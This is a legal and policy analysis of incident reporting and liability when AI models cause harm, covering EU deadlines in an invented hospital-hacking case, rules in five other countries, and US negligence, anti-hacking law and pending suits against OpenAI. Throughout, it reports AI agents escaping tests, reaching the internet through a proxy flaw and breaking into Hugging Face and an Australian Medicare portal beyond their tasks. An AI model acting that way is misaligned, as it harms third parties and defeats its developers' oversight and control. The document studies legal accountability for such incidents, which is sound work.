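It isn't clear whether an agent that escapes from a test counts as a malicious actor. According to Hardwareluxx, OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July through a previously unknown flaw in a proxy, a program that stores copies of software packages. If that happened today, the proxy's maker could argue that nobody had acted with malice, though reporting the flaw would be safer.

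If a developer does not report an incident, a victim has few formal ways to complain. The AI Office's public complaints tool does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build their own AI systems on a model have a separate channel, and the developer's employees and contractors can report anonymously through a whistleblower tool. A hospital attacked with the model cannot use any of these channels. Neither can a partner that uses the model only to secure its own network, unless its professional connection with the developer qualifies it for the whistleblower tool.

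### The invented case

The developer in the invented case gave European partners access on 1 February 2027, so it had placed its model on the EU market before anything went wrong. The timetable assumes that the developer has signed the Code and that the careless partner is an EU company covered by NIS2. On 15 March, the German hospital discovers the break-in, and the developer connects the break-in with its model and learns of the patients' injuries. The intruders got in through a flaw in remote-access software and saw patient records. The hospital reports the flaw to the software's maker on 16 March.

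| Deadline in 2027 | Who reports, and to whom | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 March | Partner to its national cybersecurity authority | 24 hours after noticing the outsiders, if this is a significant incident |
| 13 March | Partner to the same authority | Fuller report under NIS2 |
| 16 March | Hospital to Germany's Federal Office for Information Security | 24 hours after discovering the break-in |
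| 16 March | Developer to the AI Office | 5 days after learning of the unauthorised use, if that alone is a serious cybersecurity breach |
| 17 March | Developer to the AI Office | 2 days after learning of the hospital's disruption, if it was serious and irreversible |
| 17 March | Software maker to the cybersecurity authorities | 24 hours after learning that intruders exploited the flaw, with a fuller report by 19 March |
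| 18 March | Hospital to the Federal Office and the data protection authority | 72 hours, under NIS2 and the GDPR |
| 20 March | Developer to the AI Office | 5 days after linking the model to the break-ins, if they are serious cybersecurity breaches |
| 30 March | Developer to the AI Office | 15 days after learning that patients suffered serious harm |
| 13 and 18 April | Partner and hospital, in that order, to their cybersecurity authorities | Final reports under NIS2 |

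Only the last of the developer's four deadlines clearly applies. The outsiders' use of the account exposed no weights, so it is doubtful that the 16 March deadline applies. Whether the 17 March deadline applies depends on whether the hospital can recover. A week of cancelled operations is serious but not irreversible, while the permanent loss of its records might be irreversible too. The break-ins themselves are a stronger case for a report by 20 March. A cautious developer would send a short report on 16 March and correct it later, instead of spending the first days arguing about how to categorise the incident.

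In the EU, the patients' injuries are enough to make the incident reportable, whereas in California the developer could argue that they weren't reportable because they didn't result from a loss of control. But none of these rules requires the developer or the partner to warn the hospital directly, so if the hospital hadn't discovered the break-in itself, it would have found out only if one of them or an authority told it.

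The developer would probably describe the attack on the Californian logistics firm in the same report, since the same outsiders carried it out. The AI Office might then know about a $40 million break-in that the developer never had to report to California. As Arnold and Llerena point out, the Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign authorities, but only those with which it has a confidentiality agreement.

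## The rules in other countries

By 12 August 2026, OpenAI had recorded that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website. It told the government 29 days later, and no Australian law seems to have set a deadline for doing so. The United Kingdom, China, South Korea and Japan have much the same gap, because their reporting deadlines mostly apply to the organisation that was attacked, not to the developer of the model that carried out the attack.

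### The Australian Medicare portal

The agent's task was to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, it was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so this wasn't a restricted release. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password, read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

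After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI began reviewing billions of earlier runs and discovered the break-in. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, travelled to California in early September to meet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. But the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the government received no notification until 10 September, as quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

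OpenAI sent that notification by email at 2.42 am to an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, collects security tips from the public. Staff read it about 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and the government's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident only on 19 September, and Albanese announced it on 24 September. A 72-hour deadline would have brought the email forward to mid-August, but it could still have sat in the same inbox, so a reporting law also has to say who receives the report.

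### Which Australian duty might have applied

TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) mentions Australian laws that require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, but these laws cover only certain businesses and events. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, the operator of a critical asset must report an incident within 12 hours if it has a significant impact on the asset, and otherwise generally within 72 hours. The Cyber Security Act 2024 requires many businesses to report a ransom payment within 72 hours. Neither law required OpenAI to report what its agent had done to someone else's server.

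Australia's Privacy Act 1988 covers organisations that hold personal information. They have 30 days to assess a suspected breach, and must then notify the privacy regulator and the people affected as soon as practicable if serious harm is likely. On OpenAI's account the agent took no personal information, so the duty to notify didn't arise. Even if it had taken patient records, the duty would have fallen first on Services Australia, which held them.

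Courts can punish delay where the Act does apply. In October 2025 the Federal Court ordered a pathology company to pay A$5.8 million over a data breach. One of the company's failings was a delay of a few weeks in notifying the regulator, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Australian Clinical Labs* (2025). OpenAI faced no such penalty for a delay of about the same length.

Services Australia couldn't have forced OpenAI to disclose anything, either. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, the agency acknowledges in its plans for breaches at other organisations that it has no legislated authority to make them share information, even when a breach exposes Medicare numbers.

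### The hearing and the government's response

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that the break-in might never have become known without OpenAI's email. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee that they would welcome mandatory reporting. Anthropic said it had looked for similar incidents on Australian government systems and found none.

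According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. OpenAI can change its practice again unless a law makes these promises binding.

Several Australian experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted. The most relevant federal offence is unauthorised access to restricted data, but the lawyer Blaine Hattie said in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* that AI agents are "a poor fit" for it. An agent has no legal personality, so it can't have intent or knowledge in law. The prosecutor would have to prove that a person or the company had them, which is very difficult when the operator neither directed nor foresaw what the agent did.

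The Australian Federal Police did not open an investigation and said it had received no formal report of a crime, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government, as the victim, could have made that report itself.

Instead, it is changing the law. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of an internal review, including one to consider a new offence of failing to prevent harm. A company would commit this offence if it developed a model that engaged in harmful conduct and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm. This would avoid the problem Hattie identified, because the prosecutor would no longer need to show that anyone intended the break-in.

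The Australian government also plans to create a regulator for frontier AI companies. These companies would have to report incidents "rapidly" and let outsiders evaluate their models. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government hasn't yet defined a frontier company, a reportable incident or "rapidly". The rules would cover companies that wish to operate in Australia, but until there is a draft, it is unclear whether a developer that gives its model to three Australian banks would count as operating there.

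The parliamentary committee's final report also recommends clear reporting deadlines and evaluators who have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), it also wants to stop regulators from penalising a company based on information the company had to report, though they could still investigate independently. That would remove one reason for a developer's lawyers to advise silence, but it wouldn't necessarily stop an injured patient from using the report in a civil claim. The government expects to introduce its legislation in 2027.

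For now, a victim in Australia would sue under general law. The Australian Consumer Law makes manufacturers strictly liable for goods with safety defects, and its definition of goods expressly includes computer software. A developer could argue that it sells access to a service and never supplies the software. The strict liability rules also mainly cover injuries and damage to household property, so a business that lost revenue would usually need to prove negligence.

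No Australian authority specifically supervises restricted releases. The AI Safety Institute advises but has no statutory powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. The United States has had more control over which models Australians can use. In June 2026, US export controls briefly cut off Australian researchers and companies from the most advanced models, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *Submission* to the committee.

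### The United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested several of the models in this account, but only because their developers agreed. In October 2026 it again had access to major American models before their release, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, urged developers not to release a system whose risks they couldn't control, but he had no AI-specific power to forbid it.

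Under the UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, cloud providers and essential services such as hospitals and power companies must report significant incidents within 72 hours. A cloud host that sells access to a restricted model must therefore report significant disruptions to its own service, but not attacks that somebody carries out with the model. Data protection law also gives organisations 72 hours to report most breaches of personal data.

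The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would require a first notice of an incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. It would extend regulation to many companies that run other organisations' IT and to most data centres of at least one megawatt, according to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*. Regulators could also designate critical suppliers. A developer whose model ran inside hospital systems might be designated, but only if an incident affecting the developer could cause significant disruption in the UK.

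UK ministers added an AI clause late in the Bill's passage, tabling it on 19 October to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation will follow. Miller writes in *Cyber security* that the clause lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. When asked in the Commons for an example, the minister said he might have to provide one in writing. Miller, who works for a security firm, objects that reporting near misses would still be voluntary.

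Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause as a much stronger power that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Much will depend on the secondary legislation. Even on Smith's reading, the clause would let the government ask questions after an incident but would not require the developer to report one. It might also not cover the invented case, in which the model did exactly what the outsiders told it to.

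In the Lords, Lionel Tarassenko proposed amendments on statutory powers for the AI Security Institute, and another member proposed a single cyber regulator. The government was rejecting the single regulator when Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* was published. When MPs debated the Bill in late November, it contained the AI clause but had not yet become law.

The Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes producers strictly liable for defective products. Parliament wrote it with physical goods in mind, and it is unclear whether it covers software that customers use over the internet. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform in England and Wales, has been reviewing the Act since 2025, including how it should treat software and AI. Any reform would then need new legislation, so a victim in 2027 would probably have to rely on the current law.

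The Act in any case excludes purely commercial losses, and English courts rarely award damages in negligence for lost profits that don't result from injury or physical damage. If the logistics firm in the invented case were English, it would struggle to recover its $40 million. The hospital's injured patients would have a more conventional claim.

### China

China's main rules for generative AI, the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 excludes companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there. A developer that gave a hacking model to 60 chosen companies for their own security work would therefore probably fall outside the rules.

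The exemption might not protect a developer if a partner built its model into a public chatbot. The Measures would cover the partner, and the authorities might argue that they also covered the developer, because Article 22 counts a company as a provider even if it supplies the service through an API. A provider that discovers users breaking the law must restrict or cut off their access, keep records and report to the authorities. The Measures set no deadline in hours for that report.

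China's strictest deadlines come from its national rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025. A company that runs a network in China has four hours to report an incident graded "relatively major" or worse, and an operator of critical infrastructure has one hour. An incident is at least "relatively major" if it causes direct economic losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000) or leaks the personal information of more than a million people.

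These rules focus on the network where the incident happens. A hospital that was attacked would have to report it, but it's unclear whether the developer would. If thieves broke into the developer's own servers and copied the model's weights, the developer might have four hours to report it, provided the theft counted as a direct loss of that size.

Chinese rules from 2021 also require software makers to report a flaw in their own product to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. This deadline matters for models built to find flaws. The rules also forbid sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A Chinese partner could therefore warn a foreign maker about a flaw in its product, but could not warn the maker's foreign customers.

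China's Civil Code provides for fault-based liability in Article 1165 and strict liability for defective products in Article 1202. In a dispute over a chatbot's false answer, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated generative AI as a service and required proof of fault. That ruling makes strict liability less likely, although it doesn't bind other courts and a hacking case would involve different facts.

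The Cyberspace Administration of China supervises public AI services and can require a security assessment for those able to influence public opinion. A restricted release outside the Measures doesn't need this assessment. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so these questions mainly concern Chinese developers.

### South Korea and Japan

Of the five countries, only South Korea has a law in force that specifically covers developers of the largest models. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Article 32 applies to systems above a training threshold, which the implementing decree sets at 10^26 computing operations, the same as California's. Under the decree, the system must also use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of serious, widespread effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights.

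The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have arrangements to monitor and respond to safety incidents. It must submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The Act doesn't set a deadline for reporting an individual incident.

That test doesn't depend on the number of users, so a developer can't avoid Article 32 by limiting access to a few partners. Under a separate duty, a foreign company without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it averages a million Korean users a day, its total revenue reaches 1 trillion won (about $700 million), or its revenue from AI services reaches 10 billion won. A large developer would meet a revenue threshold even with only a few customers.

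The minister can investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop or correct them. The maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Act also applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, has no computing or user threshold. Article 7 requires businesses that develop or use AI to cooperate with government policy, and Article 16 requires the government to investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and to give companies guidance. The Act contains no penalties, so the government can ask about a restricted release but can't use this law to stop one.

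In South Korea and Japan, an incident is more likely to be reportable under older laws. South Korean online service providers have 24 hours to report an intrusion into their systems, and organisations generally have 72 hours to report a serious leak of personal data. Japan's privacy regulator expects a first report within three to five days. A separate Japanese law from 2025 adds reporting duties for critical infrastructure operators, which were due to begin by November 2026.

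Neither country's AI law creates a special right to compensation. Both countries' product liability statutes define a product as a manufactured or processed movable thing, which doesn't naturally describe a model on a remote server. A victim would therefore normally have to prove fault.

### The five countries compared

The table covers a case in which a developer gives a restricted model to companies in the country, and outsiders use it to break into a local hospital and injure patients.

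| Country | Must the developer report the attack? | Hospital's first deadline | Patients' claim against the developer | Who supervises the release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | No specific duty | 72 hours, or 24 under the Bill | Negligence; strict liability uncertain | AI Security Institute, by agreement |
| China | No clear duty unless the service counts as public | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure, if the incident is large enough | Fault; strict liability doubtful | Cyberspace Administration, for public services |
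| South Korea | No deadline for single incidents | 72 hours for a serious leak of personal data | Fault; strict liability doubtful | Minister of Science and ICT, for the largest models |
| Japan | No | 3 to 5 days for a serious leak of personal data | Fault; strict liability doubtful | No authority with power under the AI law to stop it |
| Australia | Not yet; legislation planned for 2027 | 12 hours if it is a critical hospital and the impact is significant | Negligence; strict liability possible if the model counts as goods | AI Safety Institute, as an adviser; regulator planned |

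## Who pays in the United States

No federal statute sets out who pays when an AI model harms an outside victim, so victims have to rely on older laws, mostly at the state level. Courts have barely begun to apply those laws to AI agents. Anthropic has warned investors that liability for autonomous AI is legally unsettled, according to Kovacs's *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026).

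Who pays depends largely on whether a person directed the harm. When an intruder or a partner's employee uses a model to attack someone, the attacker is liable but may have disappeared or have no money. The victim then has to show that a company is also liable. When a model acts unprompted, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, there is no human attacker, so the victim has to show that the company that built or ran the model was at fault.

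The state rules described here are mostly California's, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters there. Other states' rules are broadly similar but can differ on important points, such as how defendants share a loss.

### Negligence

A person or company that sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a kind of loss the law compensates. The likely defendants are the developer, the partner and any contractor involved.

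California requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others, but it doesn't generally require them to protect strangers from third parties, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). After an attack by intruders, a developer could argue that the intruders created the danger and that it merely failed to stop them. The victim would answer that the developer created the danger by building a model that can break into computers and giving it to dozens of companies. The victim has the better argument, and if the model acted unprompted, the developer has no third party to blame.

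The kind of loss is often a bigger obstacle. When a gas storage site near Los Angeles leaked for months, local businesses lost customers because thousands of residents had moved away. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the same court held that those businesses couldn't recover purely financial losses in negligence. Victims of hacking often have the same kind of loss. A patient hurt during a hospital outage or a firm whose equipment the intruders ruined could sue, but a shop that lost only a week of sales probably couldn't.

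### The problem of proving fault

The victim also has to establish what reasonable care would have been. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, calls proving fault the central difficulty. He points out that developers themselves can't verify whether a model will behave as intended, and that the defendant holds the relevant evidence. He thinks Hugging Face's strongest argument is that OpenAI acted unreasonably in relaxing the models' safeguards, but he isn't sure this was unreasonable, given what OpenAI knew at the time and the benefits of testing a less constrained model.

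The case for negligence is stronger now than when Weil wrote in July 2026, before OpenAI admitted that it had missed several warnings. California's complaint alleges that the company resumed its tests on 7 July without closer monitoring, according to Clubic's *OpenAI aurait perdu le contrôle de ses agents IA*. It also alleges that OpenAI monitored the reasoning of models its employees used as they worked, but not that of agents in training. If that is true, a plaintiff could argue that OpenAI already had the precaution and chose not to apply it.

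Courts sometimes let a jury infer negligence from an accident that doesn't normally happen without carelessness. The classic example is a barrel falling out of a warehouse window. This inference may not work for escaped agents. If frontier models remain dangerous even when developers take reasonable precautions, as Weil argues, an escape doesn't show that the developer was careless. He would therefore make developers strictly liable.

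A victim who sues can demand internal documents and question staff under oath, but first has to allege enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss. Hugging Face could draw those facts from OpenAI's published reports, while a small company attacked through a partner's account might not know which model was involved. A developer's published safety framework can help such a victim, because a jury may treat a broken promise in it as evidence of carelessness even though the victim can't enforce the promise directly.

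### When a criminal's act breaks the chain of causation

The defendant's carelessness must have been a substantial factor in causing the harm. A defendant can still escape liability if somebody else's later act was so extraordinary that the law treats it as the real cause.

A third party's crime doesn't usually relieve a careless defendant of liability if the risk of that crime was part of what made the defendant's conduct careless. Developers require access controls because outsiders might use a model to attack people. If a partner leaves its credentials unprotected and outsiders use them for a break-in, the partner can't escape liability just because the break-in was a crime. The result might be different if the intruders found a list of executives' home addresses in the partner's account and used it to plan a kidnapping, because developers don't restrict access to hacking models to prevent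 kidnappings.

Developers may have more success arguing that their model made no difference. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. By March 2027, a developer could argue that the intruders would have caused the same harm with a model that anyone can buy. That argument would fail if the logs showed, for example, that the intruders had tried other tools for a week without success before the restricted model found a way in within an hour.

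OpenAI is testing a broader defence in the suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that the company argues chatbots aren't liable for a criminal's use of factual information. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* that the plaintiffs have since amended their claims and that OpenAI asked the court in late November to dismiss those too. A win for OpenAI would help developers in other misuse cases, but a model that carries out a break-in does much more than supply facts.

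British Columbia is suing OpenAI in San Francisco on a different theory. It alleges that the company could have prevented a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge by warning police about the shooter's use of ChatGPT, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). If courts accept that theory, a developer that sees an attack on a hospital in its logs and doesn't warn anyone could be liable for the harm that follows.

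### How restricting access affects the developer's case

Restricting access can help a developer show that it took care, but it can also help a victim show that the developer foresaw the danger. A developer that vets its partners, limits the number of users and monitors their accounts has taken more care than a developer that sells the same model to anyone. But in a case against Anthropic, the victim's lawyer would show the jury the company's admission in June that its safeguards weren't yet strong enough for a general release.

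American judges sometimes describe negligence as failing to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a developer estimates a 2 per cent chance each year that intruders will use a partner's account to cause a $40 million loss, which is an expected loss of $800,000 a year. If short-lived access keys would halve that chance and cost $100,000 a year, they would prevent $400,000 of expected loss, and a developer that didn't require them would look careless. Its own estimate would help prove the case against it. A developer that never made an estimate could still be negligent, because courts consider what a reasonable developer would have known.

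Courts generally don't let a victim prove negligence by showing that the defendant tightened its precautions after the accident. If a developer cuts the number of partners with access from 60 to 10 after an incident, the victim generally can't use that change to prove negligence. The rule doesn't cover restrictions the developer adopted before the incident.

On balance, restricting access probably helps a developer that enforces its restrictions. A "Critical" rating for cyber capability already shows that a model is dangerous, so the restriction adds little evidence of that. A developer that announces strict vetting and then approves applicants without checking them is in a much worse position, because it has described the precaution it failed to take.

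### Product liability

Product liability is a form of strict liability. The victim must prove that the defendant supplied a product, that the product was defective, and that the defect caused injury or property damage during a use the defendant could foresee. The defendant would usually be the developer, and possibly a cloud host that sold access. California has let bystanders bring such claims since 1969, so a victim there need not have bought anything.

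Courts haven't settled whether a model is a product. In the Florida State University suits, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT isn't one. But in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the maker of a chatbot app proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

The victim would then have to identify a defect. A hacking model that breaks into a server on an intruder's instructions is working as designed, so the defect would have to be something like a missing identity check. A model that attacks targets outside its permitted scope is easier to call defective. Someone harmed by GPT-5.6-Cyber could cite GPT-6 Cyber, which exceeded its scope far less often in OpenAI's tests, as evidence that a safer design was possible, but they would still have to show that the safer design was feasible when OpenAI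 released the older model.

These rules apply to products a company puts on the market, so they would probably not cover the unreleased prototype in the Hugging Face attack. They also exclude purely financial losses, so they are more useful to injured patients than to businesses.

### Vicarious liability

An employer is liable for harm its employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work, even if it hired, trained and supervised them carefully. Weil writes that OpenAI would have been liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise. This rule doesn't make OpenAI liable for what its AI agents did, because an AI system is neither an employee nor a legal person that can commit a wrong.

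If the law treated models like employees, Weil thinks OpenAI would probably be liable for the attack, since the agents were pursuing the task it had given them. It would probably not be liable for a model that pursued an unintended goal picked up in training. That would be odd, because victims would have less protection against the models that developers control least.

A company can still be vicariously liable for what people do with the model. If a partner's security engineer carelessly points the model at the wrong company's server during an authorised test, the partner is liable for the mistake. The partner has a better defence if the engineer uses the model to attack an ex-spouse's employer out of spite. A company usually isn't liable for an independent contractor's carelessness, though it may be liable if it was careless in choosing the contractor or giving the contractor access.

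### The federal anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is mainly a criminal statute, but victims can sue under it. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), they must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected. Losses can include the cost of responding to an attack and revenue lost while a service was down, which a victim often can't recover in a negligence suit.

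The obvious defendant under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is the intruder. A claim against a developer will usually fail because the developer didn't intend the unauthorized access. The act also expressly rules out civil claims under it for negligent software design.

On 4 August 2026, in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the federal appeals court for California and other western states considered who "accesses" a website when an AI agent does the browsing. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products off the site, and in March Amazon won a preliminary injunction.

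The appeals court lifted the injunction. It reasoned that the act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and that the assistant was a tool. The user, not Perplexity, had therefore accessed Amazon's computers. The court also worried that a broader reading could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

The court ruled only that Amazon was unlikely to win, so the case continues. It left open claims under contract and tort law and wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Cooley notes that the result might change if the company had more control over the agent or if its servers communicated directly with the website.

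That second possibility matters for restricted models because many run as agents on a developer's or host's servers and connect to their targets from there. A developer therefore couldn't confidently rely on the ruling. The Hugging Face attack had no outside user, so if the agents were only tools, OpenAI was the company using them. A victim could use the court's reasoning to show who accessed the servers, but would still have to prove that somebody at OpenAI intended the access.

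### California's computer-access statute

California has its own anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA). It applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or "causes" access to it. This wording fits a developer better than the federal act's wording does, and the law has no $5,000 minimum. The owner of the computer or data can claim compensation and, in serious cases, punitive damages.

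A plaintiff would have the most trouble proving knowledge. Some OpenAI staff had known since late May that an agent had reached the internet, but knowing that agents sometimes escape isn't the same as knowing that they were inside Hugging Face's servers. The plaintiff would have to persuade the court that a company that ignores repeated warnings "knowingly" causes what follows.

Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code has prevented companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and the section doesn't remove the requirement of knowledge. OpenAI couldn't defend a claim by arguing that its agents acted autonomously, but it could still argue that nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing.

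### Unfair competition and public nuisance

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of another law, including one the plaintiff couldn't enforce directly. A private plaintiff must show it lost money or property, and can get an injunction or its money back but not damages. Public prosecutors don't need to show a loss and can also seek civil penalties. The law is therefore more useful for changing how a developer behaves than for compensating a victim.

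A public nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a river or a road. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes while knowing its dangers, and they eventually agreed to pay $305 million. A state attorney general can ask a court to order an end to a nuisance. A private victim can sue only if its harm differs in kind from everyone else's.

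Break-ins at a few private companies may not interfere with a public right, even if they are serious wrongs against each company. The court must also weigh the harm against the usefulness of the conduct. OpenAI could argue that testing is useful because it reveals dangers before release. California would reply that this is a reason to test in a secure environment.

### The pending suits

Florida sued OpenAI in June, before the Hugging Face attack, and on 28 September it asked a state court to restrict the company's development of new models. The next day Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, filed what appears to be the first suit against OpenAI over the attack. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said he sued because Hugging Face had indicated that it wouldn't, and because the chip company Nvidia had agreed to buy Hugging Face, according to California Political Review's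 *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). California filed its own complaint on 16 November. By late November, no ruling had been reported in any of these suits.

| Suit | Claims | What the plaintiff wants | Stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LASST v. OpenAI | Unfair competition, based on alleged breaches of the CDAFA | An injunction and legal fees, but no damages | Filed on 29 September in San Francisco |
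| Florida v. OpenAI and Sam Altman | That OpenAI knowingly released an unsafe product | A temporary ban on developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party, plus limits on ChatGPT | Filed in June; request for the ban made on 28 September |
| California v. OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Safer practices, repayment, surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant | Filed on 16 November in San Francisco |

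LASST doesn't own any of the computers involved, so it can't sue directly under the CDAFA and relies on unfair competition law instead. It alleges that it lost staff time, and Bot Mutiny reports that LASST's employees spent dozens of hours briefing regulators, civil society and the public about the attack. The argument is plausible because the California Supreme Court accepted a similar kind of loss from a doctors' association in 2023, but OpenAI could answer that briefing people about AI incidents is LASST's normal work.

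Winning the suit might not achieve much for LASST. It wants the court to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers, directly or through agents. If another swarm escaped and nobody at OpenAI noticed, the company could say that it hadn't broken the order. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that the suit also seeks changes to OpenAI's development practices, which would be more useful. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

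Florida's suit began as a case about ChatGPT, which the state says facilitates self-harm and violence. WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026) reports that Attorney General James Uthmeier asked a Highlands County court in September to halt the company's development work. He cited the break-ins at Hugging Face, RubyGems and an Australian government website, according to the National Law Review. OpenAI will probably argue that a Florida court can't control what it develops in California. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* reports that the company responded to Florida's actions by saying it wants AI policies that apply to the whole industry.

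The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is the most detailed complaint. It calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it supervised its tests. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and that OpenAI had disclosed 27 such incidents by then.

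If each of the two named defendants paid $2,500 per violation, 80 violations would cost them $400,000 in total. The court might instead count each of the 17,600 actions that Clubic reports the agents took during the Hugging Face attack, which would bring the total to $88 million. The state could also try to count misleading statements. Any of these sums is small for OpenAI, so the orders to change its practices and surrender profits matter more.

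*California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by withholding details of the incidents. OpenAI disputes this. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, its spokesperson said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and would keep sharing information with the attorney general. He also said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

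Anthropic's incidents support that last point, which weakens the state's claim that the attack resulted from a culture peculiar to OpenAI. But it isn't a complete defence, because a whole industry can be careless, and if every lab knew about the problem, it is harder for any of them to call an escape unforeseeable.

In a separate suit of 12 November, four nonprofits want a court to freeze frontier AI development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company because of the risk of cyberattacks and catastrophes, according to Nagle (2026), in *Just the Docs*. An order to prevent possible future harm is harder to justify than one responding to a particular attack.

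LASST's and California's suits wouldn't compensate Hugging Face. LASST seeks no damages, civil penalties go to public bodies, and Hugging Face didn't pay OpenAI any money that a court could order returned. The suits could still help later victims if they make internal documents public or establish what a careful developer should have done.

### The $40 million loss in the invented case

In the invented case, outsiders used a credential that a partner's contractor had shared, broke into a logistics firm in California and cost it $40 million in lost business. If the firm lost orders only because its staff couldn't log in for a week, the rule from the gas leak cases would probably defeat its negligence claims, however careless the partner or developer had been. The firm has a much better case if the intruders physically damaged its equipment and that damage caused the lost business. Whether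 deleted data counts as property damage is less certain.

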